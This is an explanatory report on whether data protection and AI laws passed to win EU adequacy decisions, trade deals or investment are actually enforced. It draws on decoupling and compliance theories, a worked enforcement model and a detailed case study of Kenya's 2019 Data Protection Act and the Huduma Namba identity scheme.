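# AI and Data Laws Passed for Market Access: Are They Enforced?

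## How access to a market came to depend on data and AI rules

Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, a medical file, a phone's location or a list of purchases. Many governments have passed such laws because they care about privacy. Some have passed them mainly to obtain or keep a foreign economic benefit, such as data transfers from Europe, a trade deal or investment, and some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are now suspected of having the same purpose. Laws passed mainly for such a benefit are market-access rules. The worry is that a government may gain the benefit by passing the law and then do little to enforce it.

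Most countries that write a data protection law today work from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025) set out its basic structure in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*. An organisation may process personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and follows a set of principles. It must be able to show that it meets these conditions. Individuals have rights, for example to see their data or demand its erasure. In each country, a public body called a data protection authority supervises the law, takes complaints, investigates, issues binding orders and imposes fines. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States within five months.

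### The adequacy decision

That order concerned exports of data, which EU law restricts because a company could otherwise escape the rules by moving the data abroad. The restriction goes back to a 1995 directive that barred transfers to countries without "adequate" protection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift it for a whole country by issuing an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the country protects personal data well enough. A company in Paris can then send customer records there as freely as to Berlin.

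The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page lists four steps: the Commission proposes a decision; the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gives an opinion; representatives of the member states approve the text; and the Commission adopts it. Brazil completed these steps in under five months. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) records that the Commission asked for the Board's view on 5 September 2025, received 145 pages on 4 November and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission. The member states' committee can block a decision, but according to Lynskey and colleagues, it met 25 times between the GDPR's entry into force and April 2025 and never did so. After reading every adequacy decision adopted since the system began, they argue that the Commission has sidelined expert input and accepted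 lower standards than the Board and the EU's Court of Justice set. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, including with governments whose privacy laws it assesses.

Article 45 of the GDPR sets the test for adequacy. The Commission must weigh a country's laws, its international commitments and its respect for human rights, including the rules on government access to data and the remedies open to individuals. It must also establish that the country has at least one independent supervisory authority that functions effectively. In 2015, in a case started by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The Commission has to verify this in both the rules and the practices that secure compliance with them, and to check again periodically. The GDPR now requires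 a review at least every four years. On paper, then, adequacy depends partly on enforcement, and a country with an excellent statute but an inactive regulator should fail the test.

It is harder to say how strictly the Court and the Commission apply that part of the test. The Court has struck down two adequacy decisions, both for the United States: Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both cases arose from American intelligence agencies' access to data, and the Court decided neither on the ground that a privacy regulator had neglected its work. The Commission can suspend or repeal a decision but has never withdrawn one from a country for weak enforcement. In January 2024, after a review, it confirmed all eleven remaining decisions made under the 1995 directive.

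A European company sending personal data to a country without an adequacy decision usually has to sign standard contractual clauses, a model contract approved by the Commission, and assess whether the country's laws undermine the contract. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* describes these clauses as the most relevant alternative for most organisations. The clauses work but require lawyers and paperwork, and Lynskey and colleagues report that exporters prefer an adequacy decision. Such a decision directly saves the European company money and work, and it benefits the foreign country by making its call centres, cloud hosts and research hospitals easier to hire.

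In September 2026, sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, had an adequacy decision. The table combines the list and dates from Rijo and the European Commission.

| Holder | Adopted | Scope and later history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andorra, Argentina, Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay | 2000 to 2012 | Confirmed in January 2024 |
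| Canada | 2001 | Commercial organisations only; confirmed in January 2024 |
| Japan, South Korea | January 2019, December 2021 | Each country adopted extra rules, mostly for data from the EU, to obtain the decision |
| United Kingdom | June 2021 | Renewed in December 2025; the only holder whose decisions also cover law enforcement data |
| United States | July 2023 | Only companies that certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework |
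| European Patent Organisation | July 2025 | The first international organisation to obtain one |
| Brazil | January 2026 | Mutual: Brazil recognised the EU at the same time |

The American entry, the Data Privacy Framework, is the least secure. More than 3,700 organisations relied on it in November 2026, according to Duball (2026), *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The framework depends on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police these organisations' promises, and the US Supreme Court has upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. In July, the European Data Protection Board asked for a review of the framework. EU and US officials maintain that the Supreme Court's ruling changes nothing in practice. A separate challenge to the framework is before the Court of Justice.

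Kenya is next in line for a decision but does not yet have one. Its negotiations with the EU began in 2024. The European Commission announced in *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*, dated 24 November 2026, that the technical talks had ended well and that both sides would start the formal steps.

### Trade agreements and investors

Trade agreements are a second way of tying market access to data rules. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a pact among Pacific-rim countries in force since 2018, requires each member to have a legal framework that protects the personal information of people who use electronic commerce. This is a much lighter demand than adequacy. A footnote allows a member to satisfy it with a law that only enforces companies' voluntary privacy promises, and no outside body reviews the framework every few years, so another member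 would have to complain. The EU prefers to keep privacy out of trade bargaining and holds adequacy talks separately, although the two processes can come close together. It signed its trade agreements with Mercosur, the South American bloc to which Brazil belongs, nine days before it adopted the Brazilian adequacy decision. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* describes the decision as part of that broader trade partnership.

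A government can also hope to attract investors with a recognisable data law, even where there is no agreement. A company considering moving its customer service to Nairobi cannot easily observe how a local contractor will handle its files, but its lawyers can read the statute and check that a regulator exists. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) presents adequacy as a way to unlock investment in digital services and outsourcing, and as a complement to Kenya's trade agreement with the EU. If an investor's lawyers look no further than the text, a government can reassure them by doing little more than drafting a law. An adequacy decision adds an outside examiner, which is one reason a government might want both the law and the decision.

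### How far the laws have spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies apply EU standards worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more, as Apple and Google did with much of the GDPR. In the de jure form, other governments copy the EU's rules into their own law. Only copied laws can be market-access rules, and many of them are not. CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps the GDPR's influence, attributes the copying partly to concerns that other countries share with Europe and partly to the wish to keep data flowing. One parliament can act for both reasons, which makes its motive difficult to establish from the text of a law.

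By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The long-run average is 3.3 new countries a year, but since 2020 it has been 5.4. Few countries are left to join, and Greenleaf (2025, *Global data privacy laws 2025*) judges that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first enactments. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey) reports a lower count, from a survey by the privacy professionals' association IAPP that ran to the end of 2024. The survey includes only comprehensive laws, which probably explains much of the gap.

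Neither total measures activity. India's parliament passed its data protection act in 2023, but the government did not issue the rules to bring it into force until late 2025. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* mentions new agencies in Ecuador and Indonesia, which had both passed their laws some years earlier. A country can therefore be counted for years before anyone can enforce its law.

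AI laws began to follow in 2024. The EU adopted its AI Act that spring, and its member governments celebrated it as the first of its kind and a possible global standard. South Korea's parliament passed a framework act on AI in December 2024, and Japan's passed a lighter one in May 2025. Crum doubts that the AI Act will spread beyond the EU as the GDPR did. He argues that the risks of AI are less well understood than those of data processing, and that the Act consists largely of procedures that regulators still have to fill in.

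Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no adequacy decision. A Korean company that sells a high-risk AI system in Europe must meet the EU's requirements whatever Korean law says, so a government cannot open the European market to its AI companies by copying the Act. If a government passes an AI law to gain market access, the benefit has to come through trade talks or investors' confidence, where outsiders check less.

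### Decoupling, enforcement and effect

Sociologists of organisations use the word decoupling for a gap between a formal rule and what happens under it, and they distinguish two kinds. Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organisation or a state adopts a rule and does not carry it out. Suppose a law obliges companies to report every leak of personal data to a regulator, and the government never appoints the regulator. No reports arrive, and the rule is purely symbolic: in force on paper, with no authority that applies it. (Why a government might choose this is a matter of dispute among several theories.)

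Means-ends decoupling occurs when people follow a rule but it fails to produce the result its makers intended. Consent banners on websites are a familiar example. A law requires sites to ask before they track visitors. The sites comply, and the regulator confirms that the banners are there, but most visitors click "accept" without reading them and have no more control over their data than before. Records of investigations and fines can reveal the first kind of gap, but they are nearly useless for detecting the second, which requires evidence about the people the law was supposed to protect.

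Enforcement here covers investigations, binding orders, fines, prosecutions and court awards, together with evidence that someone carries them out. It excludes guidance, training and friendly letters, though these may be useful. The evidence matters because outcomes can differ from what was announced. After the Irish order of May 2023, Meta said it would appeal. Two months later the Commission adopted the new adequacy decision for the United States, and Meta planned to base its future transfers on that decision. The fine was the largest under the GDPR, but the order to suspend transfers had lost most of its practical effect before its deadline.

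Fines are the easiest part of enforcement to count, but they are easily misread. An authority that has issued two fines in five years may be short of staff or afraid of powerful companies. It is also possible that most companies in its country obey the law, or that it prefers to warn companies, agree on changes and fine only those that refuse. The design of the system can lower the number further. Alex Greenstein, who directs the Data Privacy Framework at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November 2026 that a complaint against a participating company goes first to the company, then to an independent dispute body and then to arbitration, so that only serious cases, in Duball's account, reach the Federal Trade Commission. A short list of cases could therefore come from a working system or a broken one. Telling them apart requires knowing how many complaints came in, what became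 of them, how many inspectors the authority employs and, most importantly, what independent testers find when they check companies' conduct.

Why a government passed a law, whether its authorities enforce it, and whether it works are separate questions. Kenya's parliament passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, five years before the adequacy talks began, so the present enthusiasm for European investment does not establish what the legislators wanted. Their motive would not settle what the regulator does either. A government that cared only about the EU's approval might enforce its law seriously if it expected the Commission to examine its record every four years, while a parliament that sincerely cared about privacy might leave its regulator without a budget. Even regular enforcement may not achieve much, since a regulator can fine companies every month over the wording of their consent banners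 without giving anyone more control over their data.

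## Why a government might pass a rule and leave it unenforced

A government that passes a privacy law and then ignores its own regulator may be deceiving the European Commission. It may instead have intended to enforce the law and found that it couldn't, or it may have copied the law because modern states have such laws, without anyone deciding whether to apply it. Sociologists, development economists and political scientists developed these explanations, mostly from cases unrelated to data. The explanations differ on when to expect weak enforcement, who should know about it and what would improve it.

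### Appearances and good faith

The oldest explanation comes from the sociology of organisations. Researchers kept finding that people in schools, hospitals and companies ignored formal policies and procedures in their daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt formal structures to coordinate complicated work, but also because their society regards those structures as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work improves. For example, a company needs a No Smoking sign to avoid charges of negligence, and the sign serves that purpose even if nobody stops the smokers.

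Structures adopted this way often fit the work badly, because general rules do not suit every case and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that checked closely whether its staff followed every rule would mainly document its own inconsistencies. It therefore keeps the structure, lets staff do what the job seems to need, and inspects as little as possible. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments also avoid close inspection and accept credentials at face value, since a settled relationship is more comfortable for them than constant checking. Meyer and Rowan do not call this fraud. The people inside often work hard to make things go well behind the formal structure, and trusting them may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts.

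If states behave like this, their privacy laws should look alike while practice varies, officials on both sides should express a good deal of confidence, and nobody should measure results closely. Applying the argument about schools to states is an analogy, since Meyer and Rowan were not writing about governments that want a favour from abroad. They contrast cars, which customers can inspect and reject, with high school graduates, whose quality is much harder to dispute. The quality of data handling is also hard to dispute, because people seldom find out that a company has misused their files, so the analogy fits privacy especially well in this respect.

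*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations from policy-practice decoupling, where they adopt policies without carrying them out, towards means-ends decoupling, where they carry out policies whether or not these serve their purpose. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), a study of American nonprofits, found that implementation as well as adoption can be symbolic. Closer scrutiny of market-access rules from Brussels could therefore raise the number of audits, registrations and annual reports without improving anyone's privacy.

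It remains unclear whether decoupling is deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled for different reasons. Managers faked compliance where outsiders knew much less than the firm did. They muddled through where outsiders made incompatible demands and managers disagreed about what the situation required. A government could easily face both conditions at once if the Commission sees little of its daily practice and domestic companies want the opposite of what the Commission wants.

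### Copied institutions

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, applied the sociologists' idea to poor countries and foreign aid. They use the term isomorphic mimicry for a state adopting the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, which hides the fact that the local version does not work. Donors encourage this by rewarding new laws, organisation charts and "best practice" reforms whether or not anything else changes.

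After its civil war, Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws and installed a modern information system. It then outranked every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on the standard donor assessment. Its laws and procedures averaged a B on that assessment, but their implementation averaged a C. Ministry officials complained that the new system required management skills they did not have and that nobody had asked them what they needed. The one-grade gap is modest, and it suggests that mimicry is often partial, with some of the new rules working and others not.

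The Solomon Islands are a starker example. A foreign assistance mission gave the country a state-of-the-art courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Pritchett and colleagues describe a second mechanism, which they call premature load bearing. Reformers ask a young organisation to do too much too soon, it fails, and the failure discredits the reform. A new data protection authority with a handful of staff and a statute modelled on the whole GDPR is an obvious candidate for this kind of failure.

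They also estimated how long weak states would take to reach Singapore's level of state capability. They assumed that each country started from zero at independence and extrapolated its average rate of progress since then. The fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average, and the next group about 209. The underlying ratings are subjective, and a straight-line extrapolation over seven centuries is not a reliable forecast. But starting from zero overstates the countries' progress, so the conclusion that change is slow still holds. On this account, a Commission review four years after an adequacy decision would find a weak regulator roughly where it was.

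Their preferred remedy is to pay for results. Under "cash on delivery" aid, a donor and a government agree on a target, the government pursues it however it likes, and the donor pays once a third party has verified success. An adequacy decision looks similar on paper because effective supervision is part of the test, but the Commission grants the decision first and checks afterwards whether the country still meets the test.

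### Mock compliance in East Asia

South Korea is among the best-known cases of rules adopted for foreigners and quietly relaxed, though this kind of mimicry should be rarest in states with competent civil services. After the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, most East Asian governments promised to adopt international standards on bank supervision, accounting and corporate governance, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and rich countries. Walter's 2008 book *Governing finance* found varying degrees of "mock" compliance in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand.

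Walter's earlier working paper, *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (2004), describes the mechanism. Strict standards immediately burden a few powerful parties, such as banks that would have to admit to bad loans and the family-owned firms that borrowed from them. The benefit, a more stable economy, comes later and is spread thinly over everyone. Foreign investors and lenders, meanwhile, want to see the standards in place. If outsiders cannot easily tell real compliance from formal compliance, the government can satisfy both sides by adopting the rule and not applying it. Walter predicts that this becomes more likely as compliance becomes more burdensome and harder for outsiders to check.

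He separates four points at which compliance can fail:

- The legislature rejects the standard.
- The government passes it and then tells supervisors to look away, which he calls regulatory forbearance.
- The bureaucracy cannot or will not carry it out.
- Private companies evade it.

Foreign observers can easily see when a legislature rejects a rule, but they have trouble telling other kinds of failure apart. A government has reason to make this harder. It can underfund an agency on purpose and then tell its lenders that the failure was beyond its control.

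Walter tested the prediction by comparing two standards. The IMF's data standard asks governments to publish economic statistics. It costs companies nothing, and the IMF lists on a website which governments meet it. International accounting standards are expensive for companies and hard even for experts to monitor. By the end of 2003, eight of ten major East Asian economies met the data standard and none had fully adopted the accounting standards. The result fits the prediction, but the comparison cannot show whether cost or ease of checking matters, because the standards differ in both. Openly refusing to adopt an accounting standard is also not mock compliance, because the government is not pretending to comply.

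His figures on bank capital come closer. International rules require a bank's own capital to equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and 90% of the countries in a World Bank survey reported adopting that minimum. In early 2002 Indonesia's main banks officially averaged 19.3%, compared with 12.4% for American banks. A year later the rating agency Moody's graded Indonesian banks E for financial strength, the bottom of its scale, and American banks B. Thai banks reported a slightly higher ratio than American ones and received a D-. Ratings also reflect factors other than capital, such as the economy in which a bank operates, but gaps this large are hard to explain if the official ratios meant the same thing everywhere.

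Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, concluded that people in the region "generally feign compliance" with international rules on corporate governance. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, noted that countries with small banks and barely developed financial markets were implementing standards written for international banks with trillions of dollars in assets. Domestic need can hardly explain why they did so.

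The outside examiners in Walter's account resemble Meyer and Rowan's accrediting agencies. The IMF and the World Bank assess countries against the standards, but governments volunteer for assessment and can refuse publication. The published reports avoid blunt statements about non-enforcement. As of February 2004, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published no reports. Walter doubts that the two institutions have a strong interest in exposing failure. The same doubt is also relevant to adequacy decisions, because the Commission is both examiner and trade negotiator.

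### Rewards and threats

In Walter's account, governments respond to lenders and investors, whose demands are diffuse. The European Union makes more explicit offers, and political scientists have studied its largest one, membership, in detail. The EU required ten formerly communist countries to adopt its whole body of law before they joined. In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) concluded from case studies of many countries and policy areas that the transfer of rules depended on the credibility of the EU's conditions and on the domestic cost of adopting the rules.

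One model treats EU conditions as a bargain in which a government complies if the reward outweighs the difficulties of earning it. Those difficulties include lost votes, resistance from groups able to block the change, and shortages of money and expertise. Larger and nearer rewards work better than small or distant ones. Clear conditions work better than vague ones, which lead governments to delay or take the wrong measures. The EU must also be credible, so that the government believes it will get the reward if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

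The model implies that compliance should slip once a government has received a reward that the giver cannot easily take back. EU membership is such a reward, and Brussels has nothing comparable to withhold from a country that has already joined. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, checked this expectation against a decade of research and found that it did not hold for single market law. Between 2008 and 2015, most of the newer members received fewer formal warnings from the Commission for breaking EU law than most of the older ones, with Poland the main exception. Some researchers suspected that the newer members were complying only on paper, but studies of how members applied EU directives found no general difference between old and new.

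The expectation held for democracy and the rule of law. Governments in Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015 weakened the checks on their own power, and the EU could not make them stop. The Commission can sue a member state on its own in single-market cases, and the Court of Justice can impose fines, but the strongest sanctions for breaching democratic principles require all the other governments to agree. Turkey and North Macedonia, which are still waiting to join, made progress while membership seemed within reach and went backwards when it no longer did.

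This suggests that a country seeking an adequacy decision will make its greatest effort shortly before the decision. Its effort afterwards depends on whether the government believes it could lose the decision. It has reason to doubt that, since the Commission has never withdrawn one for weak enforcement, and European exporters would bear part of the cost if it did. The good record on single-market law is some reason not to assume that enforcement will collapse. Newer members that had built special administrative units for EU law before joining did better afterwards, so habits and trained staff may sustain enforcement after the reward is granted. But the Commission can still sue those members and the Court can fine them, which is not true of Japan or Uruguay.

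### Unwilling or unable

An older debate about treaties underlies these accounts. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) set out what became the managerial view. Chayes and Chayes argued that states mostly intend to keep treaties, because they negotiate them and accept them voluntarily. When states fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the years it takes for an economy or a society to change. On this view, clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help should achieve more than punishment. Chayes and Chayes also held that no empirical procedure could establish the general level of compliance. They treated the view that states usually comply, and the rival view that states cheat when it suits them, as starting assumptions.

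Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, largely accepted that compliance with treaties tends to be high even with little enforcement. But they argued that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They define the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. Deeper agreements need more enforcement because each party has more to gain by cheating, so high compliance with shallow agreements is not good evidence that states will comply with deeper ones.

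Market-access rules differ greatly in how much they require governments to change. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement requires so little on personal information that even near-perfect compliance would not reveal much. EU adequacy requires an effective and independent authority, which for many governments is a large departure from what they would otherwise do. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, these governments are likely to evade that requirement unless the EU punishes evasion.

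The two views call for opposite responses when a regulator isn't enforcing a rule. If the government is unable to enforce it, withdrawing market access penalizes the country for being poor and removes income that might have paid for inspectors. If the government is unwilling, training courses and grants are wasted, and it can show them to visitors as evidence of effort. Unwilling governments also have good reason to claim they are unable, as Walter observed.

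A few comparisons help to distinguish unwillingness from incapacity. A state that runs an effective tax office and a busy telecoms regulator, but has left its data authority without a chairman for three years, is probably unwilling. So is one whose data authority fines small shops but never acts against a ministry or a large bank. A government whose agencies are all short of staff can more plausibly claim incapacity. If Pritchett and colleagues are right, however, incapacity can itself result from incentives, because a government has little reason to build an organisation that works when foreigners will pay for one that merely looks right.

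### A worked example

The main ideas fit into one inequality. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and not an estimate for any country. A government has passed a privacy law and obtained a benefit from abroad. Enforcing the law costs c a year, which covers the regulator's budget and the anger of the companies it fines. Enforcement also brings a benefit D at home, such as grateful voters or less fraud. If the government does not enforce, there is a chance q each year that outsiders find the gap, in which case it suffers a loss L. Enforcement pays if

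qL + D > c.

If L is 100, c is 5 and D is 0, the left side is 100 times q, so the government gains from enforcing the law only if q, the yearly chance of discovery, exceeds 5%. At 3%, not enforcing the law loses the government an average of 3 a year but saves it 5, so it leaves the law unenforced. At 8%, the average loss would be 8 a year, so it enforces the law.

Regular reviews give a government little reason to enforce a rule if the Commission rarely acts on what they find. A review every four years that always caught a negligent government would make q about 25%, far above that threshold. But a loss of 100 assumes that the government loses its whole benefit on discovery. Suppose instead that the review notices the problem only half the time, so that q is 12.5%, and that the Commission then withdraws the decision in one case out of ten. The average loss on discovery, L, is then 10, and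 the expected loss from neglect is 1.25 a year. With L at 10, q would have to exceed 50% for enforcement to be worthwhile.

Suppose a hospital leaks its patients' files and newspapers report it. Voters begin to care, so D rises from 0 to 3 and the threshold for q falls from 5% to 2%. A government facing a 3% chance of discovery would then start enforcing the rule, although nothing has changed in Brussels. If D rises to 6, enforcement is worthwhile even with no foreign observer. When the scandal fades, D falls again, and enforcement should fall with it unless new inspectors and the first court rulings have made the work cheaper. Bursts of enforcement that follow domestic scandals therefore suggest a different motive from bursts that precede a Commission visit.

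Walter's cases suggest a third choice besides enforcing a rule and doing nothing, which is to make a show of enforcement. Take the government with an 8% chance of discovery, for which real enforcement is worthwhile. For a cost of 1, it could instead publish a polished annual report, host a conference and announce a single large fine, cutting the chance of discovery to 2%. Its total expected cost would be 1 plus 2, compared with 5 for real enforcement, so the government would do better with the show. The show is more effective if examiners rely on reports and announcements, but useless if they check how companies actually treat data.

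Even when the inequality holds, so that enforcement would pay, the government may be unable to afford it. Suppose q is 20%, so that neglect costs 20 a year, and enforcement costs 5 but the treasury has only 2 to spend. The government would gain by enforcing the rule but does not do so. More frequent reviews or harsher penalties would raise the left side of the inequality, but the treasury would still have only 2. A simpler law or inspectors shared with neighbouring countries could lower the cost to 2. Alternatively, a foreign grant of 3 would cover the difference.

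A government that refuses to fund enforcement and one that cannot afford it will both record no fines. They should respond differently to a grant for enforcement. A willing government hires inspectors, while an unwilling one cuts its own contribution or leaves the posts empty. This test can also mislead, because money and training often fail to make a weak organisation work even where everyone wants it to.

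The example also treats the government as a single decision-maker. In practice, a data authority may be eager to enforce a rule while the finance ministry controls its budget and the interior ministry is the worst offender, so c is low for one part of the state and very high for another. With that caution, the accounts lead to these expectations.

| Account | What the record should show | What would count against it |
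| --- | --- | --- |
| Meyer and Rowan | Similar laws, varied practice, little close inspection by either side | Governments that invite searching inspection |
| Bromley and Powell | More audits and reports, with no change for the people whose data it is | More activity and measurable gains for individuals |
| Pritchett and colleagues | Better scores for laws than for practice, mainly in weak states, with the gap closing slowly | Equally large gaps in capable states |
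| Walter | Weakest enforcement where rules hurt powerful firms and outsiders cannot easily check | Strict enforcement of such rules |
| Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier | Most effort just before the reward, then a decline unless the threat of losing it is credible | Steady enforcement afterwards without a threat |
| Downs and colleagues | Good compliance with shallow promises, evasion of deep ones unless someone punishes it | Deep promises kept without punishment |
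| Chayes and Chayes | Breaches mainly where rules are unclear or states lack means, shrinking with help and time | Capable states that break clear rules for years |

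## What statements, timing and legal texts show about motive

A government that wants a privacy law to protect its own citizens is likely to enforce it differently from one that wants only foreign approval. Governments don't announce that they passed a law only to please the EU, so researchers have to infer the motive from what officials said and to whom, when they acted, and whom the text protects. There is a good deal of evidence of each kind about Kenya's Data Protection Act, and it supports both motives.

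### Kenya's 2019 Act

President Uhuru Kenyatta signed the Act on 8 November 2019. Reuters' *Kenya passes data protection law crucial for tech investments* (2019) described it as compliant with EU legal standards and linked it to the government's desire for more investment in information technology. Officials told Reuters that weak safeguards for personal data had kept the sector from reaching its full potential. On the same day, Kenyatta met executives of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to People Daily's *Uhuru signs Data Protection Bill into law, meets Amazon executives*, the meeting followed up on a discussion in Washington the year before. Teresa Carlson, an AWS vice president, said the law paved the way for an "edge location" in Nairobi, a site from which nearby users can reach Amazon's services faster.

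The matching dates are weaker evidence of motive than they seem, because the two sides had been talking for a year and could have timed the visit to suit the signing. A visiting executive also has good reason to praise her host's new law. AWS gave no figure for the investment, according to Financial Fortune's *Kenya passes data protection law crucial for tech investments*, a longer version of the Reuters story. Still, the government plainly wanted investors to notice the law.

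Ten days earlier, Kenya's members of parliament had given other reasons for the law. In the debate of 29 October, recorded in the National Assembly of Kenya's *Hansard Summary* (2019), majority leader Aden Duale moved the bill to carry out Article 31 of the 2010 constitution, which protects privacy. He said parliament should have done this within five years. He also complained about prisoners who phone Kenyans from a maximum security jail to tell them they have won money. Other members described political parties that had enrolled people without asking them, probably using records from mobile money shops. One said bank staff had revealed his account balance to an opponent during a campaign.

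Two of the first sixteen speakers gave trade or investment as a reason for the bill. Godfrey Osotsi said it would help Kenya trade with Europe, but described the constitutional right as its primary purpose. Jennifer Shamalla argued that India, the Philippines and Ghana had won call-centre work because they had data protection laws, and that Kenya was missing out. India had no comprehensive data protection act until 2023, so its outsourcing industry had grown without one, but her argument could still have won votes.

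The committee that examined Kenya's Data Protection Bill, 2019 held public meetings in six counties and received sixteen written submissions. The National Assembly's *Report on the Consideration of the Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019) lists Google, Amnesty International, the Kenya Medical Association and an association of digital lenders among the contributors, but no foreign government.

### The identity scheme

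Kenya's constitution obliged it to pass a law, but parliament did so only in November 2019, four years after the deadline that Duale mentioned. A dispute over identity cards explains that date better than the constitution does. In December 2018 parliament had authorised a central population database, known as Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number"), and allowed the government to collect fingerprints, facial images, DNA and GPS coordinates. Three petitions against it reached the High Court early in 2019, including one from the Nubian Rights Forum, which supports a minority whose members struggle to obtain identity papers. In April the court let registration continue but barred the government from making it compulsory or collecting DNA. The government later claimed to have registered 36 million people.

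Duale's bill had its first reading in July, and the court heard the case in September. Mutung'u and Satar (2020), in *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY*, report that the government cited the still unpassed bill as one of the safeguards that made the database acceptable. Parliament passed it between the hearing and the judgment. William Kisang, who chaired the committee, told members he believed the government was waiting for the law before issuing the numbers.

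The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya* also describes the Act as a response to mounting criticism of the scheme, but the organisation was part of the Forum's legal team. The accounting firm Deloitte had no such stake, and its *Kenya Data Protection Act* also attributes the speed of the legislation to concerns about the registration exercise. Rutenberg, who directed a law and technology centre in Nairobi, mentions another sign of haste in *Expert Commentary*. A private citizen had sued to stop the Act because it merged a Senate bill with another bill and the merged version never went back to the Senate. Rutenberg wrote that the government had used this shortcut before.

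He also said the whole effort to pass a data law took more than a decade, so the identity scheme did not create the demand. The scheme seems to have brought forward a law that campaigners, lawyers and some businesses already wanted. The investment argument was also useful to the government at the time, and no document shows how much weight it gave each reason.

### What the text covers

The wording of Kenya's Act is also evidence, though mostly about domestic motives. A government that cares only about foreign approval could protect only foreigners' data, which is less burdensome than a general law. Most of Japan's Supplementary Rules do this. Kenya's Act, by contrast, covers public and private bodies and protects Kenyans as well as Europeans.

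The law's principles closely follow the GDPR, but a parliament that sincerely wanted privacy would probably have started from the same text. The departures from the GDPR are better evidence of motive. Rutenberg points to section 30, which allows processing that is necessary for "any task carried out by a public authority". He feared it would authorise almost anything the government did. The clause is useful to a state that is building a population database, but it does nothing to reassure a European exporter.

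Observers disagreed about the independence of the regulator, on which adequacy partly depends. Rutenberg expected the commissioner to be relatively independent because funding would come directly through parliament, although the president would choose from three shortlisted candidates. Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System* argued that the office's legal form did not give it enough institutional or financial independence. The campaign group, which had supplied an expert witness against the identity scheme, wanted a statutory commission instead.

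In January 2020, Kenya's High Court struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates and allowed the rest of the scheme to proceed only under a comprehensive regulatory framework. The judges found the new Act insufficient because they held that a law adequately protects data only once the authorities put it into operation, which they had not done. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, records that Kenya had no data commissioner until November 2020, a year after the Act was signed, and that the draft regulations of May 2021 did not take effect immediately.

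The government decided to issue the identity cards anyway in the month of that appointment. In October 2021 the High Court quashed the decision because the government had skipped the assessment of privacy risks required by section 31 of its own Act (Kenya Law, 2021). Even if ministers had hurried the Act through to rescue the scheme, its opponents were able to use the Act against it. Litigants can use a law regardless of why it was passed, provided that the courts are independent enough to apply it.

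### Kenya's adequacy talks

The foreign motive became much more explicit once an adequacy decision was on offer. In May 2024 the EU's deputy ambassador, Ondrej Šimek, announced the adequacy talks at a conference of African regulators in Nairobi. He promised that a decision would boost digital trade, give Kenya access to a European data economy worth over €800 billion and make research data easier to obtain (*Opening remarks by European Union Deputy Ambassador Ondrej Šimek*). He also said the EU and Germany had helped the Kenyan regulator with training and study visits.

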